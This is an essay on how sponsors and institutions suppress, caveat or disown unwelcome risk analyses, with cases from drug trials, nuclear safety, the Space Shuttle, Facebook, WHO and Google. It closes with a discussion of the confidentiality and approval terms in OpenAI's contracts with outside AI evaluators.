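Patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions that load their organs with iron. In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, an oral drug that removes iron. The standard drug was effective but burdensome to take. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2001), which the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) commissioned. CAUT had already intervened on Olivieri's side, but the committee's three members insisted on independence before agreeing to serve.

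Apotex sponsored two trials. In 1993 Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract for a trial that compared deferiprone with the standard drug. The contract let Apotex control the release of data during the trial and for a year afterwards. The 1995 contract for a longer-running trial had no such term. In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from the longer trial that deferiprone was losing its effect, which would allow iron to build up again. She told Apotex that patients in both trials needed to know.

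Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. The hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to tell patients, and its chair directed her to do so. On 24 May 1996, when she moved to comply, Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

Apotex called this a scientific disagreement and said it could not allow Olivieri to pass such information to patients. Patients can suffer if a doctor frightens them off a drug that works. Koren later published a reanalysis that found deferiprone effective and safe, without disclosing that Apotex funded his research. Apotex also argued that Olivieri had broken the trial protocols and that the liver biopsies she used to measure iron were risky and unnecessary. CAUT's committee rejected the criticism of biopsies because the medical literature contradicted it.

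The committee's main answer to Apotex was that an investigator who has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell the participants, because otherwise they have not given informed consent to continue. That standard is lower than scientific proof, so Apotex could have been right about deferiprone and still wrong to stop Olivieri from telling patients.

Olivieri told them anyway. In February 1997 she identified another risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and she informed patients and regulators despite further warnings. She had also presented her findings at a scientific meeting, though the company tried to stop her. But the warnings still had an effect. When Rennie was preparing his 1997 editorial, she followed her lawyer's advice and refused to speak to him.

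Neither the hospital nor the University of Toronto gave Olivieri effective support before early 1999. University officials acknowledged that Apotex was behaving badly, but did little beyond asking the company to stop. For the first two years, her lawyers came from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors. Their job was to limit her legal exposure, so they sometimes advised caution when patients or other researchers would have benefited from hearing more.

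During the dispute, the university was negotiating the largest donation in its history. In spring 1998 Apotex agreed in principle to give $20 million to the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. After newspapers began covering the dispute that autumn, the two sides suspended the talks until it was over and Apotex had been "cleared of wrongdoing". The university's president later wrote to Canada's prime minister, at Apotex's request, to oppose changes to drug patent rules, and afterwards apologised to the university for the letter.

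The donation may not be why the university did so little, and the hospital had other quarrels with Olivieri. Before Apotex ended the trials, she and hospital managers were already fighting over money and over plans to move some of her patients to regional hospitals. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its inherited blood disease programme and told her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns publicly. Within three weeks, after foreign scientists, CAUT and the university intervened, the hospital signed an agreement that restored her authority. Two and a half years after the first warning, it also promised to support her financially if Apotex sued her.

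Both institutions also blamed Olivieri. The University of Toronto maintained in its position statement, *Dr. Olivieri Study* (1998), that her contract with Apotex had violated university policy. CAUT's committee found that the policy had in fact allowed sponsors to impose a year of confidentiality, but it still thought Olivieri and Koren should have refused the clause.

The inquiries reached opposite conclusions. In 1998 the hospital appointed Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba to review the case. Olivieri and her supporters objected to the choice of reviewer and the way the review was set up, and refused to take part. Naimark concluded that she had failed to report the liver-scarring risk to the ethics board. A hospital committee then examined claims that she had performed unnecessary biopsies, and in April 2000 the hospital publicly referred the allegations to the university and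 the province's medical regulator.

CAUT's committee rejected both sets of findings. When Olivieri identified the scarring risk, her patients were receiving the drug under an emergency programme, not in a trial, so she had no duty to report to the ethics board. The committee had better evidence than Naimark, including Olivieri's own records, which he lacked partly because she had boycotted his review. It also knew that Koren, one of Naimark's main witnesses, had been sending anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters, which he admitted only after DNA evidence identified him. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) covers later decisions on the allegations and her exoneration.

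European regulators gave Apotex a restricted licence for deferiprone in 1999, which Olivieri challenged in court, arguing that the company had misrepresented the data. The FDA approved the drug in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was not removing enough iron. A licence means regulators think a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for certain patients, so it neither confirms nor disproves the risks she reported. Her legal dispute with the company outlasted the inquiries, and CAUT was still publishing papers about Apotex's case against her in January 2009.

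### Thomas Mancuso and the Hanford workers

Unlike Dong and Olivieri, who wanted to release findings their sponsors disliked, Thomas Mancuso first came into dispute with the US government when he refused to release findings it would have welcomed.

In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, hired the University of Pittsburgh to study whether low doses of radiation harmed nuclear workers. Mancuso led the study, which included many workers at Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, a state health researcher named Samuel Milham reported ten years later that nuclear workers there died of cancer 25% more often than other industrial workers. The AEC then asked Mancuso to publish. His statistician had so far found no sign that radiation had harmed the workers, so the AEC could have used his results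 to rebut Milham's.

Mancuso thought it was too soon for results, because many cancers take decades to appear. Jerison (2018) writes in *Dr. Thomas Mancuso, An American Hero* that Sidney Marks, the AEC official who managed Mancuso's contract, asked him to endorse a draft press release denying any link between radiation and deaths at Hanford, and that Mancuso declined. Jerison is an advocate for former nuclear workers and gives no sources for the account, but nobody disputes that officials wanted early results. Mancuso needed the right to decide when his evidence was ready, so a right to publish would not have helped him here.

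The government ended Mancuso's contract in 1977 and gave the study to other contractors. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work, blamed his failure to produce publishable results. Mancuso believed it was punishing him for refusing to contradict Milham. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated, and its *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979) largely supported the department. Officials had seriously considered replacing Mancuso years before they knew of Milham's results, and GAO criticised them for not doing so sooner.

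*The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers*, an article based on records released under freedom of information law, argues that the government funded a study it considered poorly designed because it wanted to reassure workers, then handed control to the employer once the study might show extra cancers. This is partly compatible with GAO's account. GAO's evidence shows that officials were unhappy with Mancuso before the argument over Milham, but not that they would have replaced him in 1977 if he had signed the press release.

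He still published with Alice Stewart and George Kneale the year he lost the contract, and continued his work for a while with other funding and some of his retirement savings. But according to Jerison, the department refused his request for copies of data from another site. Contractors had collected and processed the Hanford records on site, so he could not easily extend the study without the government's cooperation.

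The 1977 paper estimated that about 12 rem of radiation would double a worker's risk of dying from cancer. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Hanford workers typically received about a tenth of a rem each year from natural sources. Land (1978), in *Review of Mancuso, Stewart, Kneale*, pointed out that most other studies had found risks at least ten times smaller. Land worked at the National Cancer Institute, a government body separate from the Department of Energy, and wrote that his draft gave only his personal views.

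Land's main objection was that a worker's total recorded dose rises with every year on the job, and the risk of cancer rises with age. Workers who die later will therefore tend to have both higher doses and more cancer, even if radiation has no effect. Lung cancer was also becoming more common in the country as a whole. When Land compared workers of similar age who had died in the same period, the link with lung cancer disappeared. Only pancreatic cancer and myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, still appeared to rise with dose.

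The small numbers made those two results hard to interpret. Land had tested more than a dozen cancers, so one could easily have shown a link by chance, although he thought two chance links unlikely. Leukemia, which other studies had tied to radiation much more firmly, also showed no increase. Land suspected that another workplace exposure that accompanied radiation, such as chemicals, might explain the pattern. Even so, he wrote that the risk estimates "cannot be dismissed out of hand", because they came from measured doses in actual workers.

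Marks, Gilbert and Breitenstein, in *Cancer Mortality in Hanford Workers*, reached nearly the same result. They used a stronger method, which followed living workers as well as dead ones, and found no link between radiation and cancer overall but a rising trend for myeloma and pancreatic cancer. Among workers with more than 15 rem, three had died of pancreatic cancer, compared with one expected death. The department paid for this analysis, and Marks was the official who, by Jerison's account, had sent Mancuso the press release. GAO warned of this "image problem", in which an agency that promotes nuclear power hires its own contractors to study nuclear safety. Land's separate review gives readers a reason to trust the result despite this problem.

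Jerison overstates the evidence in calling Mancuso "totally vindicated". Later research on Hanford workers suggested that radiation received at 55 or older raised the risk of dying from lung cancer, but it could not properly separate the effects of plutonium and smoking. Mancuso may have been right that low doses cause some cancers but overestimated how many.

### Economic research at OpenAI

A sponsor's own employee has no separate host institution to turn to. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left that September after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarised the report. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources told WIRED that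 at least one other team member had left, and that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do.

OpenAI defended its economists' work as rigorous analysis that also covers disruption. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems and not only publish research on them. That is a reasonable ambition, but it gives managers grounds to hold back a study of job losses until OpenAI has a remedy to announce with it.

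OpenAI had already reorganised this work in October 2024, when it disbanded the team that advised on its readiness for very capable AI and reassigned the team's economic researchers (Fortune, 2024). Companies reorganise for many reasons, and this reorganisation does not show that anyone wanted to suppress a finding.

There is much less evidence than in the medical cases. No inquiry has compared the company's drafts with what it published, and the public account depends heavily on a departing employee and anonymous colleagues. A company is entitled to decide which research it pays for but, as with the ferry reports, readers could mistake what it publishes for a fair sample of what its economists found.

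### Who pays for the defence

Suppose the ferry operator warns the engineer that it will sue if she publishes. Her lawyer gives the operator a 5% chance of winning. A defence would cost $300,000 and losing would cost another $2 million.

Her expected cost is $300,000 plus 5% of $2 million, or $400,000. Three-quarters of that is the cost of defending a case she will probably win, so whether the university covers her matters far more to her than how good the operator's legal argument is. If the university refuses to pay for the defence and any damages, she must risk her house for a paper that will earn her no money. If it agrees, her expected cost falls to almost nothing.

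Suing would also hurt the operator, for instance through bad publicity, and its threat may be a bluff. But the engineer has to decide whether to publish before she can find out. UCSF left Dong in roughly this position in January 1995. Olivieri faced repeated warnings from a company that eventually took her to court, yet she spoke to patients and regulators within months. Unlike Dong, she had the support of a defence organisation. Legal help may not explain all of the difference, though, because Olivieri believed that her patients were in danger, while Dong's finding mainly concerned money.

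The engineer may still soften the report if ferry operators fund most of her laboratory, because paying for lawyers does not protect her next contract. A host institution can reduce that pressure by guaranteeing her salary for a period, but the institution may depend on the same sponsors. UCSF's faculty had mixed feelings about supporting Dong, and Rennie thought some feared she would drive drug companies to friendlier universities.

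Nobody knows how often this pressure changes what researchers publish. In a survey published alongside Dong's paper in JAMA, almost 20% of about 2,100 life scientists said they had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% said one reason was to slow the spread of "undesired results", which is about one in 20 of everyone surveyed. The survey did not show whether sponsors had asked for those delays or the scientists had chosen them, and an analyst who gives way before anyone makes a threat might not report a delay.

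## How institutions disown a risk analysis

The institution behind an unwelcome report can disown it even after it becomes public. Six ways of doing so are listed below, from mildest to most severe.

| Form of disavowal | What the institution does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to use a number | Bases its decisions on a different estimate | NASA and the Space Shuttle's boosters, 1983–86 |
| Attaching a caveat | Releases the analysis with its own notes on how to read it | Facebook's slides on Instagram, 2021 |
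| Issuing a rebuttal | Publishes a separate argument against the finding | Facebook's reply to press reports, 2021 |
| Withdrawing endorsement | Announces that it no longer stands behind the work | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979 |
| Withdrawing the report | Takes the work out of circulation | World Health Organization, 2020 |
| Parting with the author | Ends the author's job or contract | @stake, 2003; Google, 2020 |

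The order reflects how openly the institution rejects the work, which is a poor guide to the resulting harm. Declining to use a risk estimate doesn't harm the author and attracts little attention, but people can die if the estimate was right and a launch decision depended on it.

### NASA and the Space Shuttle's boosters

The Space Shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which nobody could shut down after ignition. In the early 1980s NASA planned to use the shuttle to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium generators, so the government needed to know how often a launch might end in an explosion. The shuttle would also carry Centaur, a liquid-fuel rocket for sending the spacecraft on to other planets. An Air Force report called that combination a "veritable bomb", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo*.

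In 1983 the Air Force had Teledyne Energy Systems review the existing estimates of the shuttle's failure rate. Teledyne made nuclear generators for spacecraft, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of launching them. Robert Weatherwax, a risk consultant, and William Colglazier, a physicist, wrote the review. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, which relayed a Boston Globe story in 1986, reported that they applied the documented failure rates of solid rocket boosters in Air Force, Navy and NASA missile programmes to the shuttle. They estimated that a booster would fail about once in 35 launches. They judged this the most likely of 14 kinds of failure that could destroy a shuttle.

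Accounts disagree about which NASA figure the 1 in 35 contradicted. The Crimson put Teledyne's estimate at about 10 times NASA's official one, which would make NASA's roughly 1 in 350. Later retellings usually give NASA's figure as 1 in 100,000, almost 3,000 times lower than Teledyne's. Teledyne was probably responding to different figures. An earlier study for NASA had found that solid-fuel boosters failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA set that record aside and assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgement. Teledyne reviewed these assumptions and concluded that the optimistic estimates had "no quantitative justification at all", adding that the earlier study had clearly acknowledged this.

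The tenfold gap may come from another figure reportedly in Teledyne's review, a failure rate of about 1 in 100 suggested by the boosters' track record. That is ten times NASA's assumption of 1 in 1,000. If it was the rate for a single booster, a launch with two would fail about 1 time in 50, which is not far from 1 in 35.

The 1 in 100,000 figure became famous after the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that it was a "design objective", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. Missing a design target is different from making a bad forecast, but NASA had also used the number as a forecast. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that NASA required the analysts on its early studies to treat its own experts' opinions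 as data. Those experts put the chance of booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, with no formal analysis to support it. The studies therefore estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in several thousand.

The 1986 press coverage of the Teledyne study supports a milder description than the common one, which is that its sponsor or NASA rejected it. Neither the Crimson nor the Los Angeles Times reported that the Air Force had repudiated the study, and the Crimson treated 1 in 35 as the Air Force's own estimate. NASA hadn't commissioned the study, so it had nothing to withdraw, and it went on using lower figures. NASA came closer to disavowing the earlier study, which it had paid for, when it kept the report but replaced the failure rate.

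The government did not adopt 1 in 35 either. A panel assessing nuclear launches for the White House, with members from NASA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department, settled on a booster failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Three professional risk analysts had based their work for the panel on 1,903 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets. The Los Angeles Times did not name the analysts, and they may have drawn on Teledyne's study. A rate of 1 in 1,000 implies about two failures in 1,903 launches, far fewer than other counts found, so the panel had probably already allowed generously for the shuttle's better design. Even so, its Pentagon member testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" far enough to reach NASA's figure.

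The panel had raised the disagreement with NASA several times, and it was still unresolved when Challenger exploded. The panel's three chairmen told Congress about the disagreement but declined to elaborate, because the White House had told them not to speak without permission.

NASA mistrusted the historical record because, Silveira argued, it ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. NASA had also tried this kind of calculation for the Apollo moon missions in the 1960s, with results "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Paté-Cornell and Dillon partly support him. The Apollo analysts had entered a cautiously high failure rate for each part, so the combined result made success look far less likely than it turned out to be. That was a good reason to redo the calculation with realistic inputs, but NASA largely gave up on such calculations.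 *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, held in NASA's own archive, blames that decision for an unnecessarily dangerous shuttle design.

The physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's argument more closely in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people near the launch site, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures happened on early flights of new designs. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, so a rate of 1 in 50 per booster becomes 1 in 25 per launch, and 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 50.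 Teledyne's 1 in 35 falls between those two launch rates.

NASA wrote in a safety document from February 1985 that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noted that NASA dismissed the history of rocket failures but appealed to the history of successful crewed flights. He asked why, if engineering judgement was to replace statistics, NASA's managers and engineers reached such different answers. For the shuttle's main engines, which were separate from the boosters, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while their managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

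Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight, when hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster. If every flight carries the same risk *p* of booster failure and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

| Failure rate per launch | Who used it | Chance of at least one failure in 25 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | Teledyne | 52% |
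| 1 in 1,000 | Interagency panel | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA | 0.025% |

Teledyne's estimate of 1 in 35 per flight implied a roughly even chance of losing a shuttle to a booster failure within 25 flights. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied a chance of about 1 in 4,000. The accident is therefore strong evidence against NASA's estimate. It is much weaker evidence that 1 in 35 was exactly right, since a rate of 1 in 100 would still have produced at least one failure in 25 launches 22% of the time.

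Teledyne's estimate may have been too high. The shuttle flew 135 times, and a booster destroyed it only once. Columbia broke apart in 2003 for a different reason, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. At 1 in 35, the expected number of booster losses in 135 flights would be almost four, and the chance of one or none would be about 10%. But NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, so the last 110 flights flew with a safer booster than the one Teledyne had assessed.

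In a retrospective study, NASA's safety office estimated the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine shuttle flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, collectSPACE reported. The study covered every way of losing a shuttle, not only the boosters.

After the accident, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that NASA relied too heavily on qualitative judgements of risk, according to GAO. NASA also had to pay for an independent risk study before it could launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered spacecraft bound for Jupiter. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the study's middle estimate of shuttle failure was 1 in 78. The study also found that plutonium from an accident would pose little risk to the public, and NASA launched Galileo in 1989. The study let officials separate the danger to the crew, which was high, from the danger to people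 on the ground. Its pessimistic estimate of shuttle failure did not end the mission, as NASA might have feared it would after Apollo.

### Facebook's notes on its own slides

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published leaked research from Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram. On one slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

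Facebook used both a rebuttal and a caveat. On 26 September its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, published a post arguing that the newspaper had misread the work. Three days later, on the eve of a Senate hearing on the subject, the company released two sets of slides with notes beside the researchers' text. A rebuttal leaves the original unchanged, so readers can compare the two. A caveat on the page reaches every reader, even those who would never look for a reply, but nobody sees the finding without the institution's interpretation.

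Facebook's main objection was correct and easy to check. The slide's headline left out that "one in three" referred only to girls who had already said they had body image problems. Suppose 40 girls in a group of 100 have such problems. One in three of those 40 is about 13, far fewer than the 33 the headline suggests. The company also noted that some of the research drew on only about 40 teenagers, and that asking people how an app affects them cannot show whether it caused their problems.

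But Facebook did not apply the last objection evenly. Raychoudhury's post stressed that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Those answers came from the same kind of question, so they are no more reliable than the answers reporting harm. Facebook also kept the underlying survey responses private, so outside researchers could check the wording of a headline but not redo the analysis.

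The timing also weakened the caveat. The researchers had written the slides for colleagues who knew how the survey worked, and a loose headline does less damage in that setting. The company added its corrections only when outsiders could read the slides. Its managers may have relied on the uncorrected version for more than a year.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the reactor safety study

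In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of a reassuring finding, whereas the institutions in the other cases distanced themselves from alarming ones.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first thorough attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, directed it for the government. His team broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that did not start, and estimated the probability of each failure. They combined these probabilities to calculate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study appeared in 1975 with a summary for general readers, which likened the chance of a nuclear accident killing many people to that of a meteorite doing so.

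Scientists outside the government attacked the study, and in 1977 the commission appointed a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The members included Frank von Hippel, a well-known critic of nuclear safety policy, and people who had worked in the nuclear programme. The group reported in September 1978.

Lewis's group praised the method and recommended that the commission use it more widely. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Data on many component failures were scarce, some of the statistics were faulty, and the team had struggled to account for single events, such as fires, that disable several safety systems at once. The group also found that the summary described the report poorly and had encouraged people to use it as proof that reactors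 were safe.

Suppose the estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A country with 100 reactors might then expect a meltdown anywhere from every 20 years to every 2,000 years. The middle figure, one every 200 years, omits this uncertainty, so a government can't use it alone to judge whether to expect an accident in its citizens' lifetimes.

The commission accepted the criticism. It withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and announced that it no longer considered the study's overall estimate of accident risk reliable. It left the full report in circulation, kept the parts of the method that the reviewers had approved, and told its staff to check where they had relied on the discredited numbers. The commission had to persuade the public that its regulation of nuclear power worked, so it had an interest in keeping a reassuring estimate.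 That makes its technical explanation for giving one up easier to believe.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One accident could not show that the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was wrong, for much the same reason that Challenger could not confirm the estimate of 1 in 35. But the accident did support the decision to keep the detailed analysis, because it began with a small loss of cooling water that the operators made worse, and Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Some people in the industry had taken the commission's statement as a rejection of the whole study, so even a carefully limited disavowal can lead readers to ignore a study's sound parts.

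### The World Health Organization's report on Italy

An institution that withdraws a report prevents readers from judging it for themselves. On 13 May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published an account of Italy's response to the first wave of COVID-19, written by Francesco Zambon's team at its Venice office. WHO removed it from its website the next day and never put it back.

The authors had written that Italy's influenza pandemic plan dated from 2006 and described its hospitals' early response as improvised and chaotic. Both statements were awkward for the Italian government, which had cooperated with the study.

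WHO said that the report contained factual inaccuracies and that the Venice office had published it too early. It denied that Italy had asked for the report's removal. It later said it saw no need to reissue the report because it had since introduced another way for countries to review their pandemic response. An agency that advises governments in an emergency has good reason to correct errors quickly, because officials elsewhere may act on what it publishes.

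Zambon believed WHO was protecting people. He said Ranieri Guerra, a senior WHO official, had pressed him before publication to write that Italy had updated its plan in 2016. Guerra had run the Italian health ministry's prevention department from 2014 to 2017, so the passage concerned his own record. Guerra denied any wrongdoing.

WHO could have settled that point by comparing the 2006 plan with the later version. Italian journalists did so and reported that the ministry had reissued essentially the same text. If other passages were wrong, WHO could have published corrections and left the rest in place. Because WHO referred only to inaccuracies in general, readers could not tell whether the errors were in the criticism of Italy or in a minor detail such as a date. People had saved copies during the report's one day online, so readers could still find it, but only as a document that WHO had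 disowned. Zambon resigned in 2021.

### @stake, Google and their researchers

The most severe step an institution can take is to cut ties with the author. Colleagues who see this happen may abandon similar work, even if the report stays in print.

Dan Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a computer security consultancy that counted Microsoft among its clients. In September 2003 he and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the risk of so many computers running the same Microsoft software. They argued that an attack that works on one machine will work on almost all of them, so a single flaw can disable a large part of the economy at once. The report appeared through a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, and it gave Geer's job title.

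A day after the release, @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. It said it had not approved his part in the report and that the report did not reflect its views. Microsoft denied asking for his removal, and nobody has shown that it asked. A company can act to please a client without being asked, as with the researchers who depended on Synthroid's manufacturer.

A consultancy has some right to decide who speaks in its name, especially when its chief technology officer signs a document that a client's rivals are promoting. A statement that Geer was writing in a personal capacity would have addressed that concern. @stake went further and dismissed him without identifying any error in the analysis, so readers learned nothing about the risk from the dismissal, only something about the company's commercial position.

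Google gave more reasons when it parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics research team. In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy needed to train the models and the prejudice the models absorb from internet text, and they thought people would mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was building such models for its own products.

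After the authors submitted the paper to a conference, Google told the authors it employed to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and set out conditions for staying at the company. Google replied that it could not meet them and was accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

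Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's explanation in an email to staff. He said the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said the reviewers thought it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Anyone could check the second complaint against the paper's references. But missing references are a routine criticism of a draft, and the usual remedy is to add them.

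Gebru's colleagues disputed the complaint about the deadline, saying reviewers had often approved papers submitted at similarly short notice. If so, Google enforced a rule on this paper that it had waived for others. A company can tighten a rule it has applied loosely, but it would normally announce the change before penalising someone under it.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. It listed four authors, with a note that seven people had worked on it and some had to remove their names at their employer's request. Google failed to stop the paper but hid part of its authorship, which made it harder for readers to see how many of Google's own specialists shared the concern.

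### Tests for a justified disavowal

An institution that disowns an analysis may know something its critics do not, or may only be protecting itself. Outsiders can rarely tell which, but they can look for steps that would be easy for an institution correcting an honest mistake but hard for one hiding a sound result. Five such steps follow from these cases.

**The reasons are specific enough to check.** Lewis's group named the weak data and faulty statistics in the reactor study, so other specialists could examine each complaint. WHO mentioned inaccuracies but gave specialists nothing to examine. NASA's argument about the shuttle falls between the two. Better design and larger safety margins could well make a booster safer than its predecessors, but NASA never showed that they made it almost 3,000 times safer, as lowering the risk from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000 required.

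**The reviewers are independent of the interest at stake.** Google's reviewers worked for the company whose products the paper criticised, and Google did not tell Gebru their names. They may have been right about the missing references, but readers had no particular reason to trust them over the authors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review was weaker because the Commission appointed the reviewers itself, but including a prominent critic partly made up for this. Full independence is hard to find in a small field, where most people who understand a hazard have worked for someone who creates it. A group whose members have opposing interests may be the best an institution can arrange.

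**The original stays available.** The commission left the reactor study in circulation, so engineers could weigh it against the criticism and return to it after Three Mile Island. Withdrawal can be right when the text does harm, for example by exposing patients' names, but the institution can then republish it without the harmful passage. A factual mistake needs a correction, which also tells earlier readers what to disregard.

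**The authors can reply.** They know why they chose their method, and may be the only people able to show that an objection misses the point. Because of the White House's instruction to the shuttle panel's members, Congress got NASA's full explanation but only part of the panel's. Authors who have lost their jobs are often freer to reply in public than those still employed, unless a confidentiality clause still binds them. Geer and Gebru both defended their work after leaving. A reply is most useful when it appears in the same place as the rejection.

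**The institution applies the same standard to findings it likes.** This may be the most revealing test, because an institution can find a respectable objection to almost any study. Facebook would have passed if it had warned that its survey could not show benefits either. NASA would have passed if it had questioned the evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 as firmly as the evidence for higher rates. Outsiders often cannot apply this test because they don't know how the institution treated favourable reports. Google's staff could question the short deadlines only because they had seen how other papers were reviewed.

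Of the cases here, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's disavowal comes close to passing all five tests. An institution whose disavowal fails may still be right about the science, so readers should weigh the original analysis as if the institution had said nothing.

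## What AI companies let evaluators publish, 2023 to August 2026

In the first outside tests of the most capable AI models, METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, evaluated early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither a right nor a duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. Outsiders did not expect a report, so they could infer nothing from the lack of one.

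METR later corrected people who thought it had audited the two models. It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations, and said it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task). It also never saw the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. The public depended on OpenAI to disclose these limits, which it did in GPT-4's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model at its release.

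### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may differ. The contracts' own terms are confidential, so an evaluator could not have released them without permission.

Two of the excerpts concern a "supplier", an evaluator who provides services to OpenAI. A supplier may use the work in research and academic publications, but not commercially, and may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also approve the text in writing before the supplier publishes or discloses anything. The excerpt with this approval requirement does not state a deadline for OpenAI's decision or grounds for refusal.

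Even without the approval term, the definition of confidential information would give OpenAI much the same power. It covers unreleased models, all their output, and whatever the supplier learns about OpenAI's business and technology through the work. It also explicitly covers the supplier's own "work product", which would include an evaluator's measurements and conclusions, whereas the ferry contract made the engineer's estimate confidential only through a loosely worded phrase.

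The definition of an unreleased model covers individual "versions and snapshots", so when OpenAI launches a model, only the version it releases falls outside the definition. Evaluators often test other versions. OpenAI gives some of them early versions, versions without safety measures, or "helpful-only" models that answer any request, including a harmful one. Results from those versions stay confidential after the launch.

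Another excerpt calls the evaluator a "researcher" and probably comes from a separate agreement. Its terms are more generous, as the table shows.

| What the evaluator wants to publish | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Results from a model before its release | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Results from the released version | Needs approval | Free to publish in noncommercial research |
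| Results from an early or unsafeguarded version, after the launch | Needs approval | Needs approval for two years, or longer for a trade secret |

Suppose a researcher finds in May that an early version of a model will help a burglar plan a break-in, and OpenAI releases a corrected version in June. She can test the June version and publish that it refuses, but she needs OpenAI's approval to add that the May version helped, so readers may never learn that there was a problem or that testing caught it. If the released version still helps burglars, she can repeat the test and publish the result without approval, but by then burglars can use the model too.

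The researcher terms also allow any disclosure that a law or court requires, provided the researcher tries to limit it and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The published excerpts contain no exception for an evaluator who finds an urgent danger and wants to warn a regulator voluntarily.

OpenAI says it approves publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Both aims are legitimate: a competitor might learn something about how OpenAI trains its models from long passages of a model's reasoning, and an evaluator can set up a test wrongly and blame the model. But a narrow redaction right would protect the secrets, and a comment period would catch most of the errors. The best argument for a broader right is probably that a company cannot list in advance every detail a rival could exploit. Even then, it could ask evaluators to delete an unforeseen secret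 without vetoing the rest.

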